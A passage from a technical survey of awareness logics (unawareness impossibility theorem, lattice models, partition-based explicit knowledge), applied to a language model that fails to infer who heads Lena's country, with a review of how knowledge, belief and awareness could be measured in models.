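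They illustrate what they want from unawareness with a man who has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. He doesn't know that they forbid it. It would also be absurd to say that he knows that he doesn't know this, since the possibility has never occurred to him. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | Statement |
| --- | --- |
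| Real states | At every world each sentence is either true or false, never both, and simple tautologies are true. |
| Event sufficiency | If two sentences are true at the same worlds, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. |
| Plausibility | U(F) ⊆ ¬K(F) ∩ ¬K(¬K(F)): someone unaware of F does not know F, and does not know that they don't know it. |
| KU introspection | K(U(F)) = ∅: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event. |
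| AU introspection | U(F) ⊆ U(U(F)): someone unaware of F is also unaware of being unaware of F. |
| Necessitation | K(W) = W: the agent always knows the event that contains all worlds. |

Real states and event sufficiency make it possible to replace sentences with events, and Dekel and colleagues call a model that satisfies both "standard".

*Theorem.* Under these assumptions, U(F) = ∅ for every event F.

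*Proof.*

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(F) &\subseteq U(U(F)) && \text{by AU introspection}\\
&\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(F))) && \text{by Plausibility, applied to the event } U(F)\\
&= \neg K(W) && \text{because } K(U(F)) = \emptyset \text{ by KU introspection}\\
&= \emptyset && \text{by Necessitation. ∎}
\end{aligned}
$$

Someone unaware of F would have to fail to know something that is true in every world, which Necessitation rules out. The proof does not assume that K comes from an accessibility relation, so it covers more than Kripke models.

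Weakening Necessitation does not help much. Without it, the first three lines still show that an agent unaware of some event does not know W. If knowledge is monotonic, so that an agent that knows an event also knows every larger one, then an agent that does not know W knows nothing. A weaker assumption is that an agent aware of some event knows W, since anyone aware of φ should know "φ implies φ". Under this assumption, an agent unaware of one event is unaware of all events and so, by Plausibility, knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a three-world model with some unawareness that satisfies the three axioms about U, but in that model an agent can be aware of an event without knowing W.

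The theorem does not apply to awareness structures because they violate event sufficiency. "f or not f" and "d or not d" are true at the same worlds, but the doctor is aware of only one of them.

### Missing concepts and missed deductions

The theorem's axioms describe people who have never thought of something, so it is not simply another proof that possible-worlds models cannot describe imperfect reasoners. Dekel and colleagues say in a footnote that by unawareness they mean failing to foresee a possibility. The plausibility axiom is wrong for someone who has merely missed a deduction. A mathematician who has spent years failing to settle a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, but she knows that she doesn't know. A language model that answers "I don't know" when asked for the head of state of Lena's country may be in the same position.

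Dekel and colleagues' opening example is closer to a missed deduction. In their variation on a Sherlock Holmes story, a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Neither made a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came, while Watson still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody could have come. Watson has every concept he needs but doesn't see what the silence implies. Earlier economists had modelled cases like this by letting the set of worlds an agent considers possible vary from world to world, without requiring these sets to form a partition. In that model Watson is unaware that there might be a human intruder but aware of being unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues reject this result as unreasonable. It is unreasonable for someone who lacks the concept of an intruder, but people who have missed a deduction can often say exactly which question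 they can't answer.

The closure proof for K already rules out missed deductions in possible-worlds models, and it uses none of the axioms about unawareness. A model can therefore solve the problem of missing concepts and leave closure intact. *Unawareness of Theorems* tries to connect the two problems. It uses several state spaces to study mistakes that come from being unaware of a theorem, while assuming that agents are otherwise rational. This approach may suit a student who has never met a particular theorem of geometry, but it seems a poor fit for Lena's case, where no theorem is missing.

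### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by using several state spaces instead of one. Each space describes the world in a different vocabulary, and the spaces form a lattice ordered from the poorest vocabulary to the richest.

Schipper explains the model with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit (ℓ) might reduce their value by $20. A potential buyer knows that an innovation (n) might raise it by $20. The owner has never thought of the innovation, the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, and neither person knows whether the event they have in mind will happen. With two propositions there are four spaces and nine states:

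| Space | Vocabulary | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full space | n, ℓ | n and ℓ; n and not ℓ; not n and ℓ; neither |
| Innovation space | n | n; not n |
| Lawsuit space | ℓ | ℓ; not ℓ |
| Empty space | none | a single state |

Projections connect the spaces by mapping each state to a state in a space with a poorer vocabulary, dropping whatever can't be expressed there. For example, "n and not ℓ" projects to "not ℓ" in the lawsuit space. At every state of the full space, the owner considers possible the two states of the lawsuit space, and the buyer considers possible the two states of the innovation space. At the states of the lawsuit space, the buyer considers possible only the single state of the empty space. In the model, the owner therefore knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Further conditions keep each person's knowledge consistent across spaces.

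An event now includes every state at which it happens, in every space whose vocabulary can express it. The lawsuit happens at one state of the lawsuit space and two states of the full space, and fails to happen at three other states. It neither happens nor fails to happen at the remaining three states, which are in the innovation space and the empty space, so the model violates the real-states assumption. An agent knows an event if it happens at every state the agent considers possible, and is aware of the event if the vocabulary of those states can express it. The buyer considers only states where the word "lawsuit" has no meaning, and is therefore unaware of the lawsuit.

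All the theorem's axioms about K and U hold in this model, including Necessitation, but the proof no longer works. Let F be the lawsuit. The agent never knows that it is unaware of F, so K(U(F)) is empty. But its negation contains only six of the nine states, the ones where F can be expressed. Knowing this six-state event amounts to being aware of F, so the chain of inclusions ends with U(F) instead of the empty set and proves only that U(F) is contained in itself.

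The lattice is more practical for game theory than an awareness structure. The lawsuit space and the empty space together form the situation as the owner sees it, and an economist can use them to work out what the owner would do. An awareness structure describes everything from outside, so showing it to the buyer would make her aware of the lawsuit.

Despite this difference, the two approaches agree on which sentences about explicit knowledge are true. Halpern and Rêgo proved that for every awareness structure that satisfies both restrictions and has an equivalence relation R, there is a lattice model in which the same sentences hold wherever they have a truth value, and vice versa. To build the lattice, they copy each world once for every possible vocabulary. At the copy of w with vocabulary Ψ, an agent considers possible the worlds accessible from w, described using only the atoms of Ψ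 that the agent is aware of. For the firm this gives 16 states instead of nine, because the construction keeps separate copies of worlds that look the same in a smaller vocabulary. Belardinelli and Schipper extended the equivalence to sentences about implicit knowledge. The lattice therefore also satisfies axiom K, and an agent in it that explicitly knows b, h and the rule about Lena must explicitly know a.

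### Replies that keep ordinary possible worlds

Elliott argues that a model can include unawareness and keep both real states and event sufficiency. On this account, the theorem is a new form of an old problem, closure under logical equivalence. Let G be the event that Iggy is unaware of F. By KU introspection, Iggy can never know G, so "Iggy does not know G" is true in every world. In a standard model, that makes it the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining", which Iggy does know. Iggy therefore knows that he does not know G, even if he is unaware of G, and Plausibility fails. Anyone who identifies what we know with sets of worlds has already accepted this kind of result, absurd as it sounds, because on that view knowing one tautology means knowing them all. Elliott concludes that, for knowledge, defenders of possible worlds should reject the part of Plausibility about knowing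 that one doesn't know.

Elliott recommends rejecting KU introspection for belief. If philosophers convinced Iggy that nobody is ever aware of any proposition, he would falsely believe that he was unaware of propositions he had thought about at length. This is a good counterexample, but Elliott's formal model does not show that rejecting KU introspection is enough. At the first of the model's three worlds, Iggy cannot distinguish the second from the third, so he is unaware of the event that contains only the second. He does not believe this event at any world, so "Iggy does not believe it" is true at every world. He therefore believes that he does not believe it, which violates Plausibility, a principle the model was meant to preserve.

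A smaller model, with two worlds, does preserve it. At the first world, the agent is aware only of the empty event and the event containing both worlds, and believes only the latter. At the second world, the agent is aware of every event and believes every event except the empty one. Plausibility, AU introspection and Necessitation all hold, but the agent believes both an event and its negation at the second world.

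Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, question whether the axioms must hold at every world. A model contains some worlds only to represent what an agent considers possible, and there is no reason the agent should satisfy the axioms at those worlds. They construct a three-world model in which the agent is unaware of an event at the actual world, and all of Dekel and colleagues' axioms still hold there.

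They also prove a new impossibility result that needs its axioms to hold at only one world. Suppose that an agent aware of an event's negation is also aware of the event, and that an agent aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. Then an agent aware of any event F is aware of every event G. F is the same event as "F and W", where W is the set of all worlds, so the agent is aware of W. W is the negation of the empty event, so the agent is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and G", so the agent is aware of G.

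Vocabulary-based awareness satisfies both of these axioms, so it must be awareness of sentences, or of something else more finely divided than sets of worlds. Holliday rejects the axiom about conjuncts for events. Someone can be aware of the event that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium, a standard solution concept in game theory, without having the more general concept of a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the event that they play a Nash equilibrium is the same set of worlds as the event that they play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. The person is aware of that set of worlds but not of the event that they play a correlated equilibrium. Holliday's model of awareness of events also avoids Dekel and colleagues' theorem, by weakening one of their axioms. But its agents remain "logically perfect within the domain of their awareness",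 so, like the lattice, it cannot represent an agent that fails to combine two facts it knows.

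## Awareness as a partition of possible worlds

In Fagin and Halpern's logic, awareness limits which sentences an agent can know explicitly but doesn't affect which worlds the agent can tell apart. A student may have learned a theorem of geometry but not be thinking of it. Her information rules out every world where the theorem is false, but she can't use the theorem to tell such a world from the actual one until it comes to mind.

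Two partitions of the worlds describe her situation. The information partition groups worlds she cannot tell apart using her information, and the awareness partition groups worlds that differ only in propositions she is unaware of. A world where the theorem is false can be in a different information group from the actual world but in the same awareness group. Since 2023, a small group of logicians in Japan has published several logics in which explicit knowledge depends on both partitions.

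### Two shopkeepers

*Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, 2023) introduced Awareness Logic with Partition to describe how agents reason about each other. In its example, the owners of two convenience stores are each deciding whether to expand, which is risky because poor harvests have raised costs. One owner is aware of a new supplier that sells at half the current price, while her rival has never thought of it. If the supplier exists, each owner's information is enough to determine what the other will do, but if it doesn't, neither can tell.

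Suppose that the supplier exists and both owners will expand. The rival is aware of the proposition that the other owner will expand, and it is true in every world compatible with his information, so in Fagin and Halpern's logic he explicitly knows it. He also explicitly knows that she knows his plan. But both conclusions depend on a supplier he has never thought of. In Awareness Logic with Partition, he cannot tell the actual world from one that differs only in lacking the supplier. In that world his information doesn't settle whether she will expand, so he knows neither that she will expand nor that she knows his plan.

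The owner who is aware of the supplier mistakenly assumes that her rival is too. Kubono and colleagues therefore give each knowledge operator two labels, one for the agent who knows and one for the agent from whose viewpoint we describe that knowledge. The owner can attribute to her rival awareness only of propositions she is aware of herself. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono, 2024) replaces the two labels with chains of agents, such as "what she believes he believes she is aware of". This logic can express that the rival does not know her plan, although the rival as she imagines him does.

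### From two partitions to explicit knowledge

In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) dropped the viewpoint labels and let awareness vary between worlds instead. They call the result Awareness-Based Indistinguishability Logic. Its models are vocabulary-based awareness structures in which R is an equivalence relation. Each world w has a set 𝒜(w) of atomic propositions, which is the same for all worlds in the same group of the information partition. Only the definition of explicit knowledge changes, and the new definition has four steps.

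1. **Awareness equivalence.** Two worlds look the same to the agent if its awareness is the same at both and they agree on everything of which it is aware:

$$w \approx v \quad \text{iff} \quad \mathcal{A}(w) = \mathcal{A}(v) \text{ and } w, v \text{ agree on every atom in } \mathcal{A}(w).$$

The groups of this relation are the awareness partition.

2. **Composition.** Start at w, move to any world t that looks the same, and then to any world v that the agent's information leaves open at t. In symbols, w ≈ t and tRv. Call this a double step from w to v.

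3. **Transitive closure.** Write wSv if some sequence of one or more double steps leads from w to v.

4. **Explicit knowledge.** Write Cφ if φ is true at every world v with wSv. Then

$$M, w \models E\varphi \quad \text{iff} \quad M, w \models A\varphi \text{ and } M, w \models C\varphi.$$

*Claim.* S is an equivalence relation, so it also partitions the worlds.

*Proof.* Every world looks the same as itself and can access itself, so S is reflexive. Joining two sequences of double steps gives another, so S is transitive. For symmetry, take a double step from w to v through t. One double step leads back from v to t, since v ≈ v and vRt. Another leads from t to w, since t ≈ w and wRw. Reversing every step of a longer sequence in this way leads back to its start. ∎

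The combined partition is at least as coarse as each of the other two, so whatever is true throughout a combined group is also true throughout the information group inside it. Explicit knowledge therefore implies both implicit knowledge and awareness. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, implicit knowledge and awareness together also imply explicit knowledge, but here they do not.

Logicians use the same construction to define common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Cφ means that φ would be common knowledge between two agents, one with accessibility relation R and the other with ≈. Kubono and Tojo adapt the axioms for C from the logic of common knowledge and prove their system sound and complete. Like the logic of common knowledge, theirs is not compact, so an infinite set of sentences can be unsatisfiable even though every finite part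 of it is satisfiable. One example is the set containing the sentence that Cφ is false and, for every positive number n, the sentence that φ is true after n double steps.

### The geometry exam

The new definition is meant for the student who gets stuck on the geometry exam although she is aware of the answer, that angle x is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof concerns a triangle with two equal sides, and it needs three premises:

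- The two sides are equal.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.
- The two angles, one of which is x, add up to 60 degrees.

She is aware of the other two premises but not of the sum of 60 degrees, because the sum follows from the exterior-angle theorem, which she has forgotten.

Kubono and Tojo represent this last step with three worlds. In the actual world, all the premises and the answer are true. In the second, only the sum is false. In the third, both the sum and the answer are false. The student's information separates the actual world from the other two but does not separate those two from each other, because without the sum her information would not determine the size of x.

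In Fagin and Halpern's logic, she explicitly knows the answer because it is true in the only world her information leaves open. Here, however, the actual world looks the same to her as the world where only the sum is false. That world is in the same information group as the one where x is not 30 degrees, so her combined group contains all three worlds and she does not explicitly know the answer. Her classmate is aware of everything in the proof and can tell all three worlds apart by awareness, so the classmate's combined group contains only the actual world and the classmate knows the answer.

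Economists had already described this effect of awareness on knowledge. *Unawareness of Theorems* (*Economic Theory*, 2013) describes a property called "Awareness Leads to Knowledge", in which someone who becomes aware of a theorem can come to know an event they were already aware of. Someone unaware of a theorem may also wrongly conclude that another person doesn't know an event, when that person knows it because of the theorem.

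### Lena's citizenship

Lena's case has the same structure if the unnoticed premise is b, that she is a citizen of Japan. As before, h is "H is Japan's head of state" and a is "H is the head of state of Lena's country". World w is the actual world.

| World | b | h | a | (b ∧ h) → a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | true | true | true | true |
| v | false | true | true | true |
| u | false | true | false | true |

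In world v, Lena is not Japanese, but H is still her country's head of state. This could happen if H were head of state of two countries, as the British monarch is of Britain and Canada. The agent's information separates w from v and u but does not separate v from u. Suppose that the agent is aware of only h and a at every world. Its awareness partition then puts w and v in the same cell, because they differ only in b.

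| Awareness set | Information partition | Awareness partition | Combined partition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {h, a} | {w}, {v, u} | {w, v}, {u} | {w, v, u} |
| {b, h, a} | {w}, {v, u} | {w}, {v}, {u} | {w}, {v, u} |

The model also shows why the definition needs the transitive closure. One double step leads from w to u, by way of v, but one double step from u leads only to v or back to u, and a second is needed to reach w. Without the closure, u would count as a possibility at w, but w would not count as a possibility at u.

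Here is what the agent knows at w with the awareness set {h, a}:

| Sentence | I | A | C | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | yes | no | no | no |
| h | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (b ∧ h) → a | yes | no | yes | no |
| a | yes | yes | no | no |

In the last row, the agent implicitly knows a and is aware of it, but does not explicitly know it. If we add b to the awareness set, the combined group of w shrinks to w alone. All four sentences are true at w, and the agent explicitly knows them all.

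This changes the prediction about yes/no questions. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, asking "Is H the head of state of Lena's country?" should be enough to produce the answer. Here, the agent can remain unaware of b after that question, and therefore ignorant of a. A question that makes the agent aware of b without giving it new information about Lena's citizenship, such as "Could Lena be Japanese?", should help.

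The agent in this model also explicitly knows that it does not explicitly know a, because it is aware of a and lacks explicit knowledge of a at all three worlds. A language model in this state could correctly answer "I don't know". The edited models that Shi tested sometimes answered "Japan" instead, which suggests that b was available to them. If an unnoticed premise caused that error, the premise was more likely h, and exchanging b and h in the table would represent this. The name of the old head of state still cannot count as explicit knowledge, because it is the wrong answer.

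### How much depends on world v

The agent fails to know a partly because the model contains v. If we remove v and keep w and u, the awareness set is still {h, a}, but the agent can now tell w from u, because a is true at one and false at the other. The combined group of w then contains only w, so the agent explicitly knows a while being unaware of b.

Kubono and Tojo start from the view that an agent explicitly knows a conclusion only if it is aware of everything needed to infer it. Their logic allows models that fit this view, but it also allows models that don't, such as the smaller model. Someone who builds a model has to decide that without b the agent's information would leave open whether a is true, and add v and its link to u to represent this. In Lena's case, a researcher can get some independent evidence about this by asking the language model the question before editing in her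 new citizenship. If the language model already names H, it doesn't need b, and the link between v and u is a mistake.

In Fagin and Halpern's logic, v has no effect on which sentences are true at w. The operators depend only on the agent's awareness and on the worlds reachable by R, and R leads from w only to w. Every sentence therefore has the same truth value at w as in a model containing only w. Under the new definition, the agent explicitly knows a in the one-world model but not in the three-world model. So no sentence of Fagin and Halpern's logic, even with vocabulary-based awareness, means the same as the new Ea. Kubono and Tojo use a similar pair of models to prove that their language is more expressive. Their language can also express everything the older one can, because it still contains I and A.

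For sentences about plain facts, the two definitions can disagree only if worlds that look the same to the agent come with different information.

*Proof.* Suppose instead that the information always matches: if two worlds look the same, then every world accessible from one looks the same as some world accessible from the other. Take any sequence of double steps from w. At its start the agent is at w, which is accessible from itself. Each double step moves to a world that looks the same and then to one accessible from there. Since the information matches and R is transitive, the new world looks the same as some world accessible from w. By repeating this argument, we find that every world in the combined group of w looks the same as some world accessible from w. So if the agent is aware of a fact and the fact is true at every accessible world, it is true throughout the combined group. ∎

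In Lena's case, w and v look the same, but the agent's information settles a at w and not at v.

An older logic also connects awareness with telling worlds apart, but it gives the opposite answer about Lena. *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2013) defines "speculative knowledge" as what is true in every accessible world and in every situation, including those in other models, that the agent's awareness cannot distinguish from an accessible world. The agent in effect speculates about everything it is unaware of. At w only w is accessible, and because Lena is aware of a, a is true in every situation that her awareness cannot distinguish from w. She therefore speculatively knows a. The answers differ because the two logics take their steps in different orders. Speculative knowledge takes an information step and then an awareness step, which can't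 change the truth of a. The logic of Kubono and Tojo takes the awareness step first, which leads to v, and then moves to the worlds that the agent's information leaves open from there.

### Noticed premises still combine

If Lena's model explicitly knows b, h and the rule, then it must explicitly know a, just as in the logics of the previous section. The general principle is again closure under known implication:

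$$(E\varphi \land E(\varphi \to \psi)) \to E\psi.$$

*Proof.* Let Eφ and E(φ → ψ) be true at w. Then φ and φ → ψ are both true at every world in the combined group of w, so ψ is too, which gives Cψ. As before, awareness of φ → ψ includes awareness of ψ, so Eψ is true. ∎

The agent can also still join b and h, so with the rule it explicitly knows a. The choice of worlds makes no difference, because the proof relies only on the premises being true in the combined group.

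For a single agent, partition-based and ordinary vocabulary-based awareness logic also have the same valid principles about explicit knowledge and awareness, as long as those principles do not mention implicit knowledge.

*Proof.* Take any model of the partition logic and replace R with S. The result is an ordinary vocabulary-based awareness structure, because S is an equivalence relation and the agent's awareness is the same throughout each combined group. With implicit knowledge now defined by S, Fagin and Halpern's definition gives the agent the same explicit knowledge as before. In the other direction, take an ordinary structure and a world w, and keep only the worlds accessible from w. This does not affect what the agent explicitly knows at w. Every remaining world can access every other, so S is the same relation as R, and the two definitions agree. ∎

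Halpern's axioms for explicit knowledge therefore still hold, as does the table of when each closure principle can fail. The partition logic changes how explicit knowledge relates to implicit knowledge. An agent can implicitly know a conclusion and be aware of it, yet not know it explicitly because it has not noticed a premise. But an agent that has noticed every premise and explicitly knows them all can't fail to combine them.

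Replacing R with S also helps to compare this logic with the lattice models of Heifetz and colleagues, because Halpern and Rêgo's construction then gives a lattice model in which the same sentences about explicit knowledge and awareness hold. Kubono (2026) tries a more direct translation in *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness*, which aims to keep implicit knowledge as well and leaves the comparison of explicit knowledge for later. In this translation, moving to worlds that look the same corresponds to moving to a state with a smaller vocabulary, so the relation ≈ records whose viewpoint we are taking. But the translation seems to need a further condition. In Lena's model, w and v become one state when we drop b from the vocabulary. By the definition, the agent at this state considers only that state possible if we start from w, but also considers the state for u possible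 if we start from v.

Kubono and Tojo state that their logic describes what agents know after they have finished reasoning and does not model the reasoning itself. They also exclude limits on search, such as when a chess player overlooks a checkmate. That player may already be aware of every piece, square and rule, so adding propositions to the awareness set would not help. For agents with limited resources, they refer readers to other logics.

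This restriction affects how to interpret experiments. A language model may state b when asked about Lena's citizenship and h when asked about Japan, but still get a wrong in a third conversation. The partition logic can explain this if the model was unaware of b in the third conversation, where nobody mentioned Japan. Stating the two facts separately does not show that the model was aware of both when it needed them. But if a model explicitly knows b, h and the rule in the same conversation and still misses a, it resembles the chess player, and the logic cannot represent this case.

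### Gaining and losing awareness

Since the definition uses the agent's current awareness set, one can ask what happens when that set changes. Kubono and colleagues sketched operators for becoming aware and becoming unaware of a proposition, and Kubono and Tojo give simpler versions. For a set of atomic propositions Q, the operator [+Q] adds Q to the awareness set at every world and [−Q] removes it:

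$$
\begin{aligned}
M, w \models [+Q]\varphi \quad &\text{iff} \quad \varphi \text{ is true at } w \text{ after replacing each } \mathcal{A}(v) \text{ with } \mathcal{A}(v) \cup Q,\\
M, w \models [-Q]\varphi \quad &\text{iff} \quad \varphi \text{ is true at } w \text{ after replacing each } \mathcal{A}(v) \text{ with } \mathcal{A}(v) \setminus Q.
\end{aligned}
$$

Neither operator changes R or the facts at any world. In Lena's model with the awareness set {h, a}, at w, Ea is false but [+{b}]Ea is true. When the agent becomes aware of b, it can use information it already had, but it learns nothing new about Lena.

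Kubono and Tojo use these operators to explain the difference between C and I. If a plain fact is true throughout the combined group, an agent only has to become aware of it to know it explicitly. Making implicit knowledge explicit may require awareness of something else as well. For example, the agent is already aware of a but must also become aware of b to know a explicitly. They add that an agent that becomes aware of every proposition explicitly knows everything it implicitly knows.

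This last result needs an unstated condition. Suppose that p is the only atomic proposition and the agent is aware of it. There are two worlds where p is true and one where it is false. The agent can distinguish the first p-world from the other two worlds, but cannot tell those two apart. At the first p-world, the agent implicitly knows p. But the two p-worlds are awareness-equivalent because they agree on every atom, so the combined group includes the world where p is false. The agent therefore does not explicitly know p, even though it is aware of every atom. Requiring any two worlds to differ in at least one atomic proposition removes the problem, and the models of Lena and the geometry exam both satisfy this requirement.

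If the agent has the same awareness at every world, as in Lena's model, then it never loses explicit knowledge of a plain fact by gaining awareness, just as in Fagin and Halpern's logic. A larger awareness set lets the agent tell more worlds apart, so the combined groups can shrink but never grow, and a plain fact that was true throughout a group stays true throughout any smaller group within it.

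Losing awareness, by contrast, can affect sentences that remain in the agent's vocabulary. With the awareness set {b, h, a}, the agent explicitly knows a. After [−{b}] removes b, the agent is still aware of a but no longer knows it explicitly. Removing b cannot have this effect in Fagin and Halpern's logic. In the partition logic, the answer can depend on the bridge b even when the question doesn't mention it. On this view, written reasoning could help by making the model aware of b before it answers.

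## How knowledge and awareness could be measured in a language model

Whether written reasoning makes a model aware of b depends on what awareness is in a model, which the logics don't specify. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* criticizes logicians for starting with a logic that implies omniscience and then adjusting it, for example by adding awareness, without first deciding what they want to model. A theory of knowledge needs a criterion for measuring what someone knows.

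Nobody seems to have worked out how to measure awareness in language models. Four searches of arXiv found no attempt to fit an awareness structure to a model's answers. The closest terms come from Hongler and Emil's *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025). They call a model's knowledge explicit if the model usually answers correctly when asked, and implicit if some algorithm could compute the answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to text. By this definition, any model that can recognise a legal chess move has implicit knowledge of perfect play. The two terms resemble Fagin and Halpern's E and I, but there is no awareness set to connect them.

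### Three tests of whether a model knows a fact

The simplest test of knowledge is to ask the model once. According to *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), most studies turn a true statement into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and say the model knows the fact if it fills the blank correctly. But a model that answers "Berlin" here may answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

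A stricter test requires the right answer in every wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, repeating each question eight times. Let g(q) be the share of correct answers to question q. A model "encodes" a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt that recreates the passage where the fact appeared. It "knows" the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of four questions, two in each direction. A model fails this second test if, for example, it can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent.

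Researchers can also look for the fact in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case where a model knew an answer perfectly by an internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. Such information is closer to implicit than to explicit knowledge, since the model can hardly ever report it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with the example of snow, which knows nothing even when animal tracks in it carry information about the local wildlife.

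The choice of test can settle logical questions in advance, such as whether a model's knowledge is closed under logical equivalence. If a model must answer correctly in every wording to count as knowing a fact, then a model that fails on one wording does not know the fact in any of them. Closure therefore cannot fail for any two wordings in the test. Fagin and Halpern's logic was meant to describe such failures, so a fair test of it has to score each wording separately.

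A definition of belief can have the same effect. Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and one of them treats knowledge as true "belief⁺". A model believes⁺ p if

- it believes p,
- it believes everything that follows logically from p, and
- it believes nothing that implies "not p".

In a test of this definition, Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model does not know that they are. It does know this by a looser definition, which only requires a belief to lead to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters.

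Belief⁺ does not rule out the omission in Lena's case. A model that believes⁺ that Lena is a citizen of Japan (b) must believe that if H is Japan's head of state (h), then H is the head of state of Lena's country (a), because this conditional follows from b alone. But a itself follows only from b and h together, and the definition doesn't require the model to combine separate beliefs. Fierro and colleagues' appendix contains a stronger axiom, by which an agent that believes⁺ p also believes⁺ q whenever "if p then q" is true. This is far too strong under the usual truth table, because "if p then q" is true whenever q is, so an agent that believed⁺ one thing would believe⁺ every truth.

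### Why belief suits the data better than knowledge

Knowledge must be true, so experiments that teach a model false claims are better described as measuring belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on documents saying, for instance, that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, when they had actually rejected it. A score measures the degree of false belief, based partly on a multiple-choice question and partly on an open-ended one.

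Fagin and Halpern's definitions also work for belief. The partition logic needs an adjustment, because the proof that its combined relation is a partition assumes that every world can access itself, which belief does not require. A simple remedy is to let w be the world that the edit describes, where Lena is Japanese, whether or not that world is actual. The model's belief is then true at w, and the earlier tables apply unchanged.

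How firmly a model holds such a belief depends on how the model acquired it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares false facts supplied in a prompt with false facts that models learned from thousands of synthetic documents. Even models trained to accept facts from the prompt gave up the belief when a user objected over several turns. Training on documents can also change a model's related judgments. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained this way rated synthetic documents about their false fact as more realistic than the original model did.

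According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help to predict text, even if they represent the world wrongly, so on this account they are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a goal of these states, and they may then count as beliefs.

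By the same reasoning, a model's training objective determines whether coherence norms apply to it, such as the requirement not to believe both p and "not p". Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so a model trained only to predict that text is performing correctly when it reproduces them. The norm does apply to a model trained for truthfulness, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

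There are good reasons to hesitate before applying norms of rationality to a language model. Human raters reward what they believe, which may be false. A model trained for truthfulness has also learned from contradictory text, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that when such a model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is irrational or has learned its data well. Deliberately teaching a model a falsehood by editing its facts is also hardly training for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that the norms apply to a model's present state however it got there, as long as the model still aims at truth. If so, a model that believes b, h and "not a" breaks the norm of consistency, while one that believes b and h but has no view about a does not.

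A more practical approach attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, the questions were about whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. They used some of the answers to infer a degree of belief for each case, expressed as a single number, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the two cases correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

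Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models believe anything. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54 percent of philosophers said current models have no knowledge and 11 percent said they do, while computer scientists were split almost evenly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that language models have minds and finds neither decisive. Awareness logic only needs the predictive sense of belief, since it describes which beliefs occur together. But Smolin and Wilder tested whether one belief shows up consistently across questions, which is easier for a model than combining two beliefs.

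### Four measures of awareness

Suppose that an experimenter asks a model for b, for h and for the rule "if b and h then a", each in its own conversation, and gets the right answer each time. In a new conversation the experimenter then asks either the open question, "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?", or the yes/no question, "Is H the head of state of Lena's country?" Assume that the model has the same information throughout, so that it implicitly believes a, and treat b, h and a as atomic propositions. The predictions depend on how one measures awareness:

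| The model is aware of a proposition if … | Fagin and Halpern's general awareness | Vocabulary-based awareness | Partition logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| it is in the prompt or the text so far | Right on the yes/no question, may miss the open one | Same | May miss both, but right on the yes/no question if the text also mentions b and h |
| it is decodable from activations where the next step needs it | Right if a is decodable, even if b and h are not | Same | Right if all three are decodable, may miss a if b or h is not |
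| the model gives it when asked directly | No prediction | Right on both questions | Right on both questions |
| the model can settle it within a fixed amount of computation | Right exactly when it can settle a in time | Same, and a model that misses a does not explicitly believe the rule | Same as vocabulary-based, and a model that can settle a but not b must reach a without b |

No cell lets a model with this information name the old head of state. That answer would still have to come from different information.

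Checking the text is the easiest measure to apply. It makes the first two logics agree, because a prompt that contains the rule also contains a, which is part of the rule, and closure holds again in Fagin and Halpern's logic once awareness of a sentence includes awareness of its parts. The model is aware of whatever is in the text, but it can also be aware of things that aren't. The edited model answers "Japan" to "Which country is Lena a citizen of?", although the question does not contain b.

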